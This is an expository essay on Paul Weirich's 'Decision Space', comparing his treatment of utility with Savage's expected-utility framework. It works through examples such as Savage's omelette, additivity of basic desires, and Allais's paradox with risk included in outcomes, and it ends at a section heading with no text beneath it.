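# Paul Weirich's Decision Space: Breaking Down Utility and Revising Savage

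## Savage's framework and what Weirich changes in it

*Decision Space* (2001), by Paul Weirich, is a book on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among options when the results are uncertain. Weirich, a philosopher at the University of Missouri, writes about utility, a number for how strongly an agent wants something. Weirich (2001, *Preface*) lists three traditional ways to divide an event's utility: among the people it affects, among the possible worlds it may bring about, or among the goods and bads it realizes. A possible world is a way things might go, specified in at least every detail the agent cares about. Weirich aims to combine the three ways into a single method.

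In *Expected Utility Analysis*, the book's third chapter, Weirich (2001) uses a new workplace safety standard as an example. An analyst can break down the standard's utility by the people it affects and by their goals. If nobody knows whether the standard will reduce injuries, the analyst can use expected utility analysis, which averages the utilities of a reduction and of no reduction for one person, weighting each by its probability. Weirich revises the best-known version of this method, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

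### The omelette

In Savage's example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and left a sixth, which may be rotten, beside it. A cook must either use the sixth egg or waste it. In the passage that *Savage's Omelet* (Jeffrey 1977) quotes, the cook can break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unseen. Savage calls these options acts and their results consequences. A state is a way the world might be that affects how an act turns out, in this case whether the egg is good or rotten.

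| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Savage identifies an act with its row in such a table. In mathematical terms, an act *f* is a function that assigns a consequence *f(s)* to each state *s*. Any such assignment counts as an act for Savage, even one that nobody could carry out. An option, by contrast, is an act the agent could really choose. The expected utility of an act is

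U(f) = Σₛ P(s) × u(f(s)).

For each state, one multiplies its probability by the utility of the consequence the act has there, and then adds the products.

The teaching notes *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* give probabilities and utilities for a two-act version, with a second bowl in place of the saucer. The egg is good with probability 0.8. Using the same bowl has utility 5 if the egg is good and −1 if it is rotten, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−1) = 3.8. Using a new bowl has utility 4 if the egg is good and 3 if it is rotten, so its expected utility is also 3.8. The cook should be indifferent when the probability of a good egg is 0.8, use the same bowl when it is higher, and use the new bowl when it is lower.

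The ranking of Savage's third act, throwing the egg away, depends on how its consequences are described. An extra dish lowers utility by one unit in these figures, so suppose a five-egg omelette without one is worth 4. If the cook does not mind waste, throwing the egg away yields 4 in both states and is the best act. If wasting a good egg also lowers utility by one unit, the act's expected utility falls to 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 and it is the worst. *Decision Theory, Lecture 1* makes the general point using Savage's terms "small world" and "grand world". A small-world table leaves out things the agent cares about, such as what else there is to eat, while a grand-world table would include them all.

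### What the theorem derives from preferences

The calculation above started with probabilities and utilities. Savage instead assumes only that the agent has preferences among acts, and he derives the probabilities and utilities from them.

Savage infers the cook's degrees of belief from preferences among bets. If the cook would rather bet a prize on the egg being good than on a coin landing heads, the cook presumably thinks a good egg is more likely than heads. Finer comparisons narrow the range. Suppose the cook prefers betting on the egg to betting that at least one of two coin tosses lands heads (probability 3/4), but prefers betting that at least one of three tosses lands heads (7/8) to betting on the egg. The cook's probability for a good egg then lies between 3/4 and 7/8. One of Savage's axioms guarantees events of arbitrarily small probability, so further comparisons can narrow the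 range without limit.

Once the probabilities are known, utilities can be derived from preferences about gambles. Suppose having no omelette has utility 0 and a six-egg omelette has utility 1. If the cook is indifferent between a sure five-egg omelette and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of six eggs and a 1/4 chance of none, the five-egg omelette has utility 3/4. The end points of the scale are arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same omelette would have utility 4, and no preference would change.

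The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states Savage's theorem for a finite set of consequences. If an agent's preferences satisfy six axioms, then exactly one probability function and, apart from the choice of zero and unit, one utility function yield expected utilities that rank the acts as the agent does. An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms therefore chooses as if maximizing expected utility, but need not calculate it.

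The derived numbers may not describe anything in the agent's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that preferences could satisfy the axioms but be disconnected from the person's actual beliefs and desires, though they suggest that the expected utility reading is the best explanation of such preferences. Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism*, arguing that theorems of this kind can neither characterize degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the rule of maximizing expected utility.

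### Four assumptions that attract objections

Critics have concentrated on four of Savage's assumptions. The most discussed is the sure-thing principle. Savage illustrates it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that one party would win the next election, and would also buy if he knew that the other would. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. The axiom itself is more general and concerns four acts and an event E, which is a set of states:

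| | E occurs | E does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

An agent who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer *f′* to *g′*, because the options in each pair differ only if E occurs, and they differ in the same way in both pairs. The economist Maurice Allais described a case that challenges this principle. Many people take a sure $2,400 over a gamble with a 1 percent chance of nothing, yet take the slightly riskier of two gambles when both will probably pay nothing. These choices violate the principle but don't seem irrational.

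Savage also assumes that a consequence is equally desirable in every state. He needs this assumption to infer an agent's beliefs from their bets. Otherwise, an agent might bet on a state because the prize is worth more there, not because they think the state is more likely. Lemonade violates the assumption because it is better on a hot weekend than on a cold one. The usual fix is to include the weather in the consequence, as in "lemonade in hot weather".

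That repair makes a third difficulty worse. Savage's agent must rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state and so put sure consequences into the same ranking as gambles. One constant act yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Once the weather is part of the consequence, some acts must also yield lemonade in hot weather when it is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the more detail a consequence contains, the more of these impossible acts there are, and that it is hard to see why a rational agent should have preferences about them. According to the encyclopedia, Gaifman and Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough for essentially the same theorem, so the objection may be less damaging than it looks.

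Finally, the agent's choice must not affect how likely the states are. A smoker who defines the states by how long she will live breaks this condition, because smoking shortens life. She could use other states, such as how her body is disposed to react to tobacco. But to pick suitable states, she must already have beliefs about what depends on her choice. This is a problem for Savage's method, which was meant to extract beliefs, but not for a theorist who starts from them.

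### Utility as a strength of desire

Weirich starts from beliefs and desires. In his later book *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, he takes probabilities to be rational degrees of belief and utilities to be rational degrees of desire. A degree of desire is a number that represents an attitude, and the attitude exists whether or not anyone has assigned it a number. The index of another later book, *Models of Decision-Making*, distinguishes "realist" from "constructivist" views of utility and lists degrees of desire as theoretical entities, the status physicists give to things they infer from their effects. The chapter on expected utility in *Decision Space* fits the realist view, because it defines an option's possible outcomes so that the agent can know their utilities by introspection alone, which presupposes that the agent has attitudes to introspect.

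This changes the status of the expected utility formula. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causal Decision Theory*, Weirich calls the equality between an act's utility and its expected utility "normative rather than definitional". If utility is a strength of desire, a person can mistakenly want a bet more than its prospects warrant, and the formula gives the strength the desire ought to have. That mistake would be impossible if utility were defined as whatever number represents the person's preferences as maximizing expected utility.

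These norms are demanding, and Weirich states them first for idealized agents. The third chapter of *Decision Space* adopts and elaborates a set of idealizations. Weirich later describes ideal agents as reflecting without effort, knowing every a priori truth they entertain, and being aware of their own beliefs and desires. In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, Weirich (2018) compares starting with idealizations and then relaxing them to the physics of gases. Boyle's law relates pressure to volume at constant temperature, and a more general law lets temperature vary. Similarly, a first model of choice assumes a fully informed agent, who picks the option whose world has the highest utility. The next model drops full information, and an option's utility becomes the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the worlds it might bring about. The idealizations also remove an excuse available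 to real people, who may not be irrational if they fail to maximize utility because the calculation was too hard.

### The principle of pros and cons

Without a theorem guaranteeing that the formula holds for every orderly agent, Weirich needs another reason to accept it, and he looks for one in the principle of pros and cons. Under this principle, an agent finds an option's utility by listing the considerations for and against it, counting each once, and adding their weights. Each way of breaking down utility must therefore count every consideration exactly once.

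In the cook's problem, breaking the egg into the bowl has one pro, a 0.8 chance of a six-egg omelette, with a weight of 4, and one con, a 0.2 chance of ruining everything, with a weight of −0.2. This list passes the test because exactly one of the two states must obtain, so the list neither repeats nor omits a chance. A careless list could easily fail. If the cook wants a large omelette only to please the guests, then "a large omelette" and "pleased guests" are a single consideration, and adding both would inflate the option's utility.

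The principle requires the agent to add weights, but it does not justify setting the weight of a chance equal to its probability multiplied by the utility of what it is a chance of. An agent who gave extra weight to bad chances could also list each consideration once and add. Even a neat division into states does not guarantee a complete list. In *Expected Utility's Promotion*, the online edition of the book's fourth chapter, Weirich (2009) considers the objection that dividing by states omits risk, because an option's risk depends on the whole set of its possible outcomes and does not appear in any single one. He replies by including the risk in the outcomes.

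### What Weirich can drop, and what he owes in return

Savage needs preferences about impossible acts because without enough preferences he cannot determine the agent's probabilities and utilities. Someone who takes desires as given does not need them. The cook can want a six-egg omelette to a certain degree without ranking an act that makes one out of a rotten egg. Someone who takes desires as given can also drop the requirement that a consequence be equally good in every state, which served to separate beliefs from desires when preferences were the only evidence for either. And if the agent's beliefs about what depends on the choice are also taken as given, the formula can use the probability of a state if the agent takes the option, instead of the plain probability of the state.

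Weirich keeps the weighted sum but changes when two outcomes count as the same. If the choice does not affect how likely the states are, a state in which two options have the same outcome gives neither an advantage, so something like the sure-thing principle follows from the sum and he does not need it as an axiom. If the choice does affect how likely the states are, the principle can fail, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. When two options share a good outcome in some state and one of them makes that state more likely, the shared outcome favours that option.

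Weirich's approach requires an account of how people know and measure their utilities. He says they know them by introspection. This works for ideal agents, who are stipulated to know their own minds, but it is much less secure for actual people. Weirich gives the example of a college graduate who cannot say precisely how attractive life as a physician would be, and he allows that a utility may stay imprecise however long she reflects. Many economists would raise a more basic objection, that behaviour directly reveals preferences and nothing else about a person's desires.

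Savage's utility scale has no natural zero. This is harmless for Savage, who only averages utilities, but not for Weirich, who also computes a world's utility by summing the basic desires and aversions it satisfies or frustrates. Suppose one world satisfies two desires worth 2 and 3, and another satisfies a single desire worth 4.5. The first world has the higher total, 5 to 4.5. If we lower every figure by one, as Savage's theorem permits, the second has the higher total, 3.5 to 3. Sums therefore require a fixed zero, and in his later work Weirich sets it at the attitude of indifference, with desires above it and aversions below. Adding utilities across people is harder still, because two people can have identical preferences, even among gambles, while one cares far more than the other.

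Weirich also holds that the principles governing degrees of desire, including the expected utility principle, help define those degrees. This is in tension with his claim that the expected utility principle is a norm people can break. The two claims are compatible if a person breaks the norm only occasionally, but if someone broke it constantly, there would be little basis for assigning particular numbers to their desires.

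*Decision Space* keeps Savage's division of a decision by states, his probability-weighted sum, and his rule of choosing an option with the highest total. It redefines the outcome as a whole possible world, with the option's risk included. It also extends the formula to states that depend on the option, and it adds the breakdowns by goals and by people, which Savage's framework does not contain. These contrasts come from comparing the two theories. In his published summaries of the preface and the two chapters on expected utility, Weirich does not mention Savage. He contrasts his version with "standard formulations", and the only theorist he names is Allais. The index of *Models of Decision-Making* does list Savage, on the same pages as the sure-thing principle and Allais's paradox.

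## Basic desires and aversions, and the utility of a possible world

The expected utility formula requires a utility for each possible world that an option may bring about. In *Intrinsic Utility Analysis*, the second chapter of *Decision Space*, Weirich (2001) computes this utility from the agent's goals. He starts from a traditional method that gives each goal a weight, which is positive if the option achieves the goal and negative if the option frustrates it. The option's utility is the sum of these weights. For example, reading *War and Peace* may achieve the goal of absorbing Tolstoy's novel but frustrate the goal of painting the house.

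If one goal rests on another, as the cook's wish for a large omelette rested on the wish to please the guests, adding both weights counts the same consideration twice. Weirich therefore adds only the weights of desires and aversions that do not rest on others, and he measures these weights with a narrower type of utility.

### Intrinsic and comprehensive utility

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something because of its own features, while an extrinsic desire is for something because of what it may bring about. Aversions divide the same way. Intrinsic utility is the strength of an intrinsic attitude, measured with indifference as zero. In *Change in the Decision Sciences*, Weirich adds that the intrinsic utility of an event depends only on what the event implies a priori, meaning what a person can work out from its description without further evidence. Comprehensive utility depends on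 everything that would be true if the event occurred.

Intrinsic and comprehensive utility can have opposite signs. Suppose a patient is certain that a bitter medicine will cure her. For her, a bitter taste has an intrinsic utility of −2 and health has one of 10. Drinking something bitter implies a bitter taste but not a cure, which she knows about only from her doctor. The intrinsic utility of drinking the medicine is therefore −2. Its comprehensive utility, if nothing else is at stake, is −2 + 10 = 8.

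These figures depend on the description. "Drinking a bitter medicine that will cure me" does imply a cure, so its intrinsic utility is 8. As a description includes more of what the agent cares about, the gap between intrinsic and comprehensive utility shrinks. The two are equal for a possible world, because a world's description covers every feature the agent cares about. Weirich relies on this equality to find a world's comprehensive utility by adding intrinsic utilities.

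Intrinsic utility resembles an older idea in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes the philosopher G. E. Moore's proposal to find out what is good in itself by imagining each thing existing in complete isolation. Weirich's intrinsic utility, however, depends on what a particular agent wants, not on what is good. If someone wants fame for its own sake, that desire receives its full weight even if fame is worthless.

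### When an attitude is basic

Weirich calls an intrinsic attitude basic if and only if none of the agent's other intrinsic attitudes is among her reasons for it. Suppose an agent wants health with strength 4 and wisdom with strength 3, and wants the combination because she wants each. Her desire for the combination is intrinsic, since being healthy and wise implies being healthy, but it is not basic, because the other two desires are her reasons for it. Health and wisdom should together contribute 4 + 3 = 7 to the utility of a world in which she has both. Adding her desire for the combination would make the total 4 + 3 + 7 = 14, counting health and wisdom twice each.

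The error grows with the number of combinations. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, gives an example about value instead of desire. A whole has three parts, A, B and C. A is worth 10 units and the others are worth nothing. The pair A and B is then worth 10, and so is the pair A and C. Someone who adds up the values of all the smaller parts, pairs included, gets 30 units for a whole that is worth 10.

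An agent can find her basic attitudes by repeatedly asking herself why she wants something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a series of such questions about goodness. Helping people is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good. For desires, the answers can show in two ways that an attitude isn't basic. If she wants money because it will buy comfort, her desire for money is extrinsic. If she wants to be healthy and wise because she wants health, her desire is intrinsic but not basic.

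Judged by these questions, the desire to paint the house is probably not basic, since most people want to paint a house so that it will look better or last longer. The *War and Peace* example therefore illustrates the traditional method. An agent who applied Weirich's refined version would have to replace both goals with the basic desires behind them.

### Adding up a world

The intrinsic utility of a world *w* is

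IU(w) = Σₐ IU(a),

where the sum runs over the basic attitudes *a* that *w* realizes. A world realizes a desire if the agent gets what she wants, and it realizes an aversion if the thing she is averse to happens. The attitudes can concern anything the agent cares about, including risk.

This formula counts only realized attitudes, but the method in the *War and Peace* example also subtracts frustrated goals. For the sake of the arithmetic, we can treat reading the novel and painting the house as basic desires with strengths 6 and 4.

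| | Read the novel | Paint the house |
|---|---|---|
| Count realized desires only | 6 | 4 |
| Also subtract frustrated desires | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

Reading ranks higher under both methods because the two methods always rank worlds in the same order. If all the desires together have strength T and a world realizes desires with total strength S, the second method gives S − (T − S) = 2S − T, which ranks worlds in the same order as S.

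The ranking can change if frustrating a desire lowers utility by more or less than satisfying it raises utility. Suppose the agent has an aversion of strength 3 to peeling paint but is indifferent to an unread novel. Reading is then worth 6 − 3 = 3 and painting is worth 4. The formula for realized attitudes can handle this case if the list includes both her aversion to peeling paint and her desire for fresh paint.

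Weirich argues from the definition of a basic attitude that the weights add. The reasons for a basic attitude are independent of the reasons for other attitudes, so realizing it has the same intrinsic utility whatever else happens. If each realized attitude contributes a fixed amount, the total must be the sum of those amounts.

The argument moves quickly from claims about attitudes to claims about events. By definition, no other intrinsic attitude is a reason for a basic one, but the strength of a basic desire might still depend on what else happens. Someone may want to hear music for its own sake and care less about the fifth concert in a week than about the first, although no other desire is involved. Weirich could answer that her basic desires are for particular amounts of music. That answer redefines the object of the desire to preserve additivity, and defenders of additivity must do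 the same to answer a better-known objection.

### Wholes that differ from the sum of their parts

Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought awareness of a beautiful object was very valuable, even though the object and awareness each have little value on their own. A pair of shoes poses little problem for adding utilities, even though a left shoe is useless without the right one. People want shoes for walking, so the desire for a single shoe is extrinsic and isn't counted in the sum. Moore's example is a more serious problem, because someone may well want the experience of beauty for its own sake.

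A defender of additivity can reply that in such cases the agent has a basic desire for the combination. Suppose she does not care about beauty that nobody sees, or about awareness of plain things, but has a desire of strength 10 to be aware of beauty. The sum then has a single term, 10, which is the full utility of the combination.

The reply faces a problem when the agent also wants the parts. Suppose she wants health with strength 4, wisdom with strength 3, and the two together with strength 9. She cannot add the combination as a third basic desire, because under Weirich's rule an event's intrinsic utility is the sum of the intrinsic utilities of all the basic attitudes whose realization it entails. Being healthy and wise would entail the realization of all three desires, so 9 would have to equal 4 + 3 + 9. To restore consistency, she could list three desires that never overlap: health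 without wisdom (4), wisdom without health (3), and both together (9). But these are strange things to want for their own sake, since most people who want health do not have one desire for health with wisdom and another for health without it.

It is always possible to list basic desires and aversions that make utility additive, which suggests that additivity may be true by definition. An exercise in *Separability*, a chapter of a textbook by Wolfgang Schwarz, gives a sense of the numbers involved. If an agent's basic desires concern ten logically independent propositions, there are 1,024 combinations of truth and falsity. With additivity, ten numbers are enough to settle the utility of every combination. But if the agent may have a separate basic desire or aversion for each combination, any 1,024 utilities will satisfy the additive formula. Additivity then rules out no assignment of utilities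 and no longer simplifies evaluation.

The formula has some content because the test for a basic attitude concerns the agent's reasons, not her totals. If she wants health and wisdom together only because she wants each, her desire for the combination is not basic, and wanting it with strength 9 is a mistake. Weirich seems to see additivity this way, since the index of *Models of Decision-Making* has an entry for a "norm of additivity", and people can violate norms. The index also has an entry for "trivial truth", which shares a page reference with the alleged counterexamples to additivity.

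But an agent accused of this mistake can always answer that she also values the way health and wisdom fit together. Someone who knew only her preferences could not tell whether this was true. Additivity therefore constrains an ideal agent who knows her own reasons, but other people would find it very hard to test.

### From consequences to worlds

In *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, Weirich (2015) argues that intrinsic utility is compositional, a weaker claim than additivity. An evaluation is compositional if the values of the parts determine the value of the whole, by addition or in some other way. The parts here are an option's consequences and the other events in its world.

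Weirich defines "consequence" as the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper do, rather than as Savage does. An event is a consequence of an option if it would occur given that option and the agent could prevent it by choosing another. This excludes past events, as well as future events that the agent cannot influence. An option is a consequence of itself, although it is not one of its own effects.

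1. Each option's world consists of the option's consequences and other events.
2. The other events occur whichever option the agent chooses, so the worlds of two options differ only in the options' consequences.
3. An ideal agent who is intrinsically indifferent between two options' consequences should therefore be intrinsically indifferent between their worlds.
4. The agent has intrinsic utilities that respect intrinsic indifference, so that two things between which she is indifferent have the same utility.
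5. It follows that if two options' consequences have equal intrinsic utility, their worlds do too.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which organic unities seem to threaten. Suppose a person who already has a left shoe must choose between a right shoe and a right glove, and she wants a complete pair of shoes for its own sake. She is indifferent between the right shoe and the glove taken alone, yet she prefers the world with the right shoe. The norm still holds because of how a consequence is defined. Having a pair would occur if she chose the shoe, and she could prevent it by choosing the glove, so the pair is a consequence of choosing the shoe even though the left shoe is not. She is therefore not indifferent between the two sets of consequences. As in the earlier reply to Moore, the norm holds because what she evaluates includes the combination.

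The third step also resembles Savage's sure-thing principle, although Weirich does not make the comparison. Savage's principle allows an agent to ignore a state in which two acts have the same consequence, much as Weirich's norm allows her to ignore events that two worlds share.

Compositionality alone does not justify ranking options by their consequences, because it guarantees that equally good consequences produce equally good worlds, but not that better consequences produce better ones. Additivity guarantees this too. In Weirich's 2018 article, the intrinsic utility of an option's world is the intrinsic utility of the option's consequences plus that of the world's other events. Suppose the events outside the agent's control, such as a happy childhood and a past illness, contribute 20 − 5 = 15. If reading the novel has consequences worth 6 and painting the house has consequences worth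 4, their worlds are worth 21 and 19. Both totals include the 15, so a person with limited time can leave it out and compare 6 with 4.

### Attributes and reasons

Decision analysts add up pros and cons in a similar way, using what they call multi-attribute utility theory. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes someone choosing between a small central flat for £800 a month and a larger suburban one for £600. An analyst would list attributes such as size, price and location, and score each flat on all of them. If the central flat scores 1, 2 and 5 and the suburban one 4, 3 and 0, the central flat has the higher total, 8 to 7.

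*Separability* points out that such scores do not depend on the agent's beliefs. In this respect they resemble intrinsic utilities. A rent of £300 can score very well as a price even though the renter would not want a £300 flat, presumably because she would expect something to be badly wrong with it. The score leaves out what the price indicates about the flat, much as the intrinsic utility of drinking the medicine leaves out the cure.

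To test whether the scores can be added, analysts ask, for example, whether the renter's preference between two sizes stays the same when the price and location change. If she values a balcony only on a quiet street, the test fails, and the analyst may replace the two attributes with a single one, such as a balcony quiet enough to use. This is the same move as in the reply to Moore, but here an observable preference prompts it. The analyst's attributes also need not be basic, since a renter wants a low rent for what else the money will buy.

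Preferences do not reveal which attributes matter. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, discusses Franz Dietrich and Christian List's version of the multi-attribute theory, in which the properties a person uses to compare alternatives depend on the situation. He imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. The coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, so the colour of the cup predicts the preference as well as the taste does, but it is not the person's reason. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define the properties used in the comparison as the reasons for the preference. Weirich's definition of a basic attitude already refers to reasons.

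Schwarz also separates reasons for wanting an outcome from reasons for choosing an option. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, but it does not belong in the sum unless the person has a basic desire for rain. She wants to stay warm and dry. A list of pros that included both "it is raining" and "I will stay dry" would count one consideration twice.

Philosophers who study value face the same problem of double counting. Perrine discusses an example based on Feldman (2000), in *Basic Intrinsic Value*. George enjoys a beer after work. He feels some pleasure, he feels some pleasure in his beer, and he feels a great deal of pleasure in his beer. All three facts may be good, but they concern one episode of pleasure, and only one should count.

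Weirich's test can handle the example if the analysis specifies amounts of pleasure. If George wants pleasure in his beer only because he wants pleasure, his desire for pleasure in beer is not basic. But a basic desire for "some pleasure" would still give the pleasure of a sip and the pleasure of a whole evening the same weight, so he needs basic desires for exact amounts. These basic desires are then more detailed than the ordinary desires that rest on them.

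Perrine wants to explain what makes a value basic, and argues against the accounts of Warren Quinn, Fred Feldman and Michael Zimmerman. Perrine thinks it is not enough to describe a basic value as one that something has regardless of its connection to other valuable things, because a full account must explain that connection. Perrine looks for the connection in the relation between parts and wholes. Weirich's definition has a similar form, but it excludes a psychological connection, between a person's attitude and her reasons for it. He does not need a theory of what makes things good, but he does need people to have definite reasons for their desires.

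Perrine also does not assume that the value of a whole is always the sum of the values of its parts, or even that the parts always determine the whole's value. Separating basic from non-basic values prevents double counting, but one can accept that distinction and still reject the additive formula. The formula also requires Weirich's further claim that each basic attitude contributes the same amount in every world.

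## Outcomes that include risk

If each basic attitude contributes a fixed amount, an agent can compute the utility of any world by addition. But when she chooses, she rarely knows which world her option will produce. Expected utility analysis handles this uncertainty by dividing the option according to states. Critics object that this division leaves out risk.

Weirich defines risk as the epistemic possibility of gain or loss. This is broader than ordinary usage, in which an option is usually called risky only if something bad may come of it. "Epistemic" means that the possibility depends on what the agent knows. For example, a bet on a coin that has already landed is still risky for someone who has not seen the result.

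An option's risk in this sense depends on all its possible results together. A gamble that pays $4,000 or nothing is risky because either may happen. An analyst who lists its results state by state will write "$4,000" and "$0", and neither entry includes the risk.

### Allais's paradox

The fourth chapter of *Decision Space* illustrates the objection with a simplified version of Allais's paradox. An agent faces two choices, and every gamble pays nothing if it fails.

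| | Smaller prize | Larger prize |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with a sure thing | $3,000 for sure | 4/5 chance of $4,000 |
| Choice between long shots | 1/4 chance of $3,000 | 1/5 chance of $4,000 |

According to Weirich, it is not irrational to prefer a sure $3,000 to a 4/5 chance of $4,000 and also a 1/5 chance of $4,000 to a 1/4 chance of $3,000. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley explain the appeal of such preferences in *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), using different prizes. People typically care more about removing a small risk of winning nothing than about slightly reducing a large one. With Weirich's prizes, choosing the sure $3,000 removes a 1/5 risk of winning nothing, while choosing the 1/4 chance of $3,000 only reduces that risk from 4/5 to 3/4.

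No utilities for money alone fit both preferences. Let u₀, u₃ and u₄ be the utilities of $0, $3,000 and $4,000. If the agent maximizes expected utility, her preference for the sure thing requires

u₃ > 0.8u₄ + 0.2u₀,

and her preference between the long shots requires

0.2u₄ + 0.8u₀ > 0.25u₃ + 0.75u₀.

Subtracting 0.75u₀ from both sides of the second inequality and multiplying by 4 gives 0.8u₄ + 0.2u₀ > u₃, which contradicts the first. The contradiction arises for any utilities, so it remains even if the fourth thousand dollars is worth less to her than the third.

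### Putting the risk into the outcome

Weirich replies that the outcome includes more than the $4,000. In *Risk's Place in Decision Rules* (2001), he takes an option's outcome to be the possible world that would be realized if the agent chose that option. If she gambles and wins $4,000, that world includes both the money and the fact that she took a risk. If she dislikes risk, this fact lowers the utility of that world and of the world in which she loses.

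An example with invented numbers shows how this reconciles the two preferences. Suppose u($3,000) = 3, u($4,000) = 3.9 and u($0) = 0. Suppose also that the risk of the 4/5 gamble lowers the agent's utility by 0.3, while the risk of either long shot lowers it by 0.15.

| Option | Utility if it pays | Utility if it fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure | 3 | – | 3 |
| 4/5 chance of $4,000 | 3.9 − 0.3 = 3.6 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 2.82 |
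| 1/4 chance of $3,000 | 3 − 0.15 = 2.85 | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | 0.60 |
| 1/5 chance of $4,000 | 3.9 − 0.15 = 3.75 | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | 0.63 |

She now prefers the sure thing (worth 3) to the 4/5 gamble (worth 2.82), and the 1/5 chance (worth 0.63) to its alternative (worth 0.60). Without the deductions for risk, the 4/5 gamble would be worth 3.12 and she would take it.

The penalty for risk applies whether she wins or loses, which distinguishes an aversion to risk from a fear of disappointment. If a penalty of 0.3 applied only when she lost, it would reduce the value of the 4/5 gamble by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, to 3.06, and she would still gamble. Disappointment could explain her preference for the sure thing only if it lowered the utility of losing by more than 0.6. Weirich's outcomes can also include regret and similar feelings, because they include everything that would be true if she took the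 option.

Some theorists think that expected utility already accounts for risk and that this reply therefore counts it twice. Economists often define risk aversion by the shape of a person's utility curve for money, so anyone who values each extra dollar less than the last counts as risk averse. Weirich treats valuing extra money less and being averse to risk as separate attitudes. An example from the philosopher Bengt Hansson, retold by Stefánsson and Bradley, supports him. A professional gambler owns one copy of a beloved book and refuses to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. He refuses because a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him, not because he fears risk. In the invented figures, $4,000 is worth 3.9 instead of 4 because each extra dollar is worth slightly less, and the 0.3 is a further deduction for the risk.

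The reply may also be circular, because an option's risk depends on the utilities of its outcomes, and those utilities now depend on the risk. Weirich answers that the two normally reach an equilibrium. If risk depends only on how far apart the outcomes' utilities are, they settle at once, because the penalty for risk lowers both outcomes of the 4/5 gamble equally and leaves them 3.9 apart. With other attitudes to risk, they take longer to settle. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 plus half the amount by which the worst outcome falls below zero. A penalty of 0.1 lowers the worst outcome to −0.1, which raises the penalty to 0.15, and further rounds bring it to 0.2. Weirich concedes that in abnormal cases the utility assignments may cycle without settling. He then allows any option that maximizes expected utility under at least one assignment in the cycle.

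He also concedes that whole worlds are hard to evaluate. An agent can no longer assign a utility to $4,000 once and use it in every gamble. Weirich accepts this difficulty because he thinks decision theory needs firm foundations more than it needs easy rules of thumb.

### Could any preference pass?

A more serious objection is that outcomes this detailed let almost any preference count as rational. Suppose someone prefers a 1/4 chance of $3,000 to $3,000 for sure. If each $1,000 is worth one unit of utility, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.75 and the sure $3,000 has a utility of 3. But an analyst can attribute to her a love of risk worth 2.5 units, which raises the gamble's expected utility to 3.25, so that her preference maximizes expected utility.

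In *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives a general recipe for fitting probabilities and utilities to an agent's preferences. The recipe assigns each option any number that respects the agent's order of preference, and it allows any choice of probabilities. It then gives each option's outcomes utilities whose average, weighted by those probabilities, equals the option's number. If an outcome includes the option that led to it, it belongs to that option alone, so the utilities chosen for one option don't limit those chosen for another. The philosopher Lara Buchak calls this problem "belief and desire proliferation", because we cannot use someone's choices to infer her beliefs or desires, or to predict what else she will choose.

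In *Risk as a Consequence*, Weirich (2016) argues that how broadly to define outcomes depends on the evidence a theory uses, which may be only the agent's preferences or may also include probabilities and utilities defined independently of them. Proliferation of outcomes is disastrous for Savage's project, which extracts beliefs and desires from preferences. For Weirich, however, the strength of an agent's attitude to risk is a fact about her, which an analyst may not choose to suit her behaviour. If the gambler's love of risk is worth only 1, the 1/4 chance of $3,000 is worth 1.75 to her, and she is mistaken to prefer it to the sure thing.

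This answer keeps the formula from being empty, but an observer who knows only an agent's choices still cannot tell whether she has violated it. Weirich's 2001 article also does not say which attitudes to risk are rational. He classes the expected utility principle as a rule of instrumental rationality, which concerns how well options serve an agent's goals, and leaves the assessment of those goals to another part of the theory. He allows that an attraction to risk may sometimes be warranted.

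John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), instead treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. "$3,000 safely" and "$3,000 after a risk" are then different outcomes only if it is reasonable to care about risk. If it is, the Allais preferences are consistent with expected utility theory. If it is not, and nothing else separates the outcomes, the preferences are irrational. This makes the theory much less empty, but nobody can apply it without first deciding which preferences are reasonable.

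A fixed measure of risk would also restrict the amounts the analyst can subtract for risk. Suppose the amount is always *k* times the standard deviation of the option's utilities, a common measure of spread, calculated before the subtraction. With the utilities above, the standard deviation is 1.56 for both chances of $4,000 and about 1.30 for the 1/4 chance of $3,000. The Allais preferences then require *k* to lie between about 0.077 and 0.115. The same *k* applies to every other gamble, so it rules out many patterns of choice. It would also rule out the invented amounts of 0.3 for the 4/5 chance of $4,000 and 0.15 for the 1/5 chance, because the two have the same standard deviation. Weirich's rule does not require this or any other measure.

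### Risky consequences and sure things

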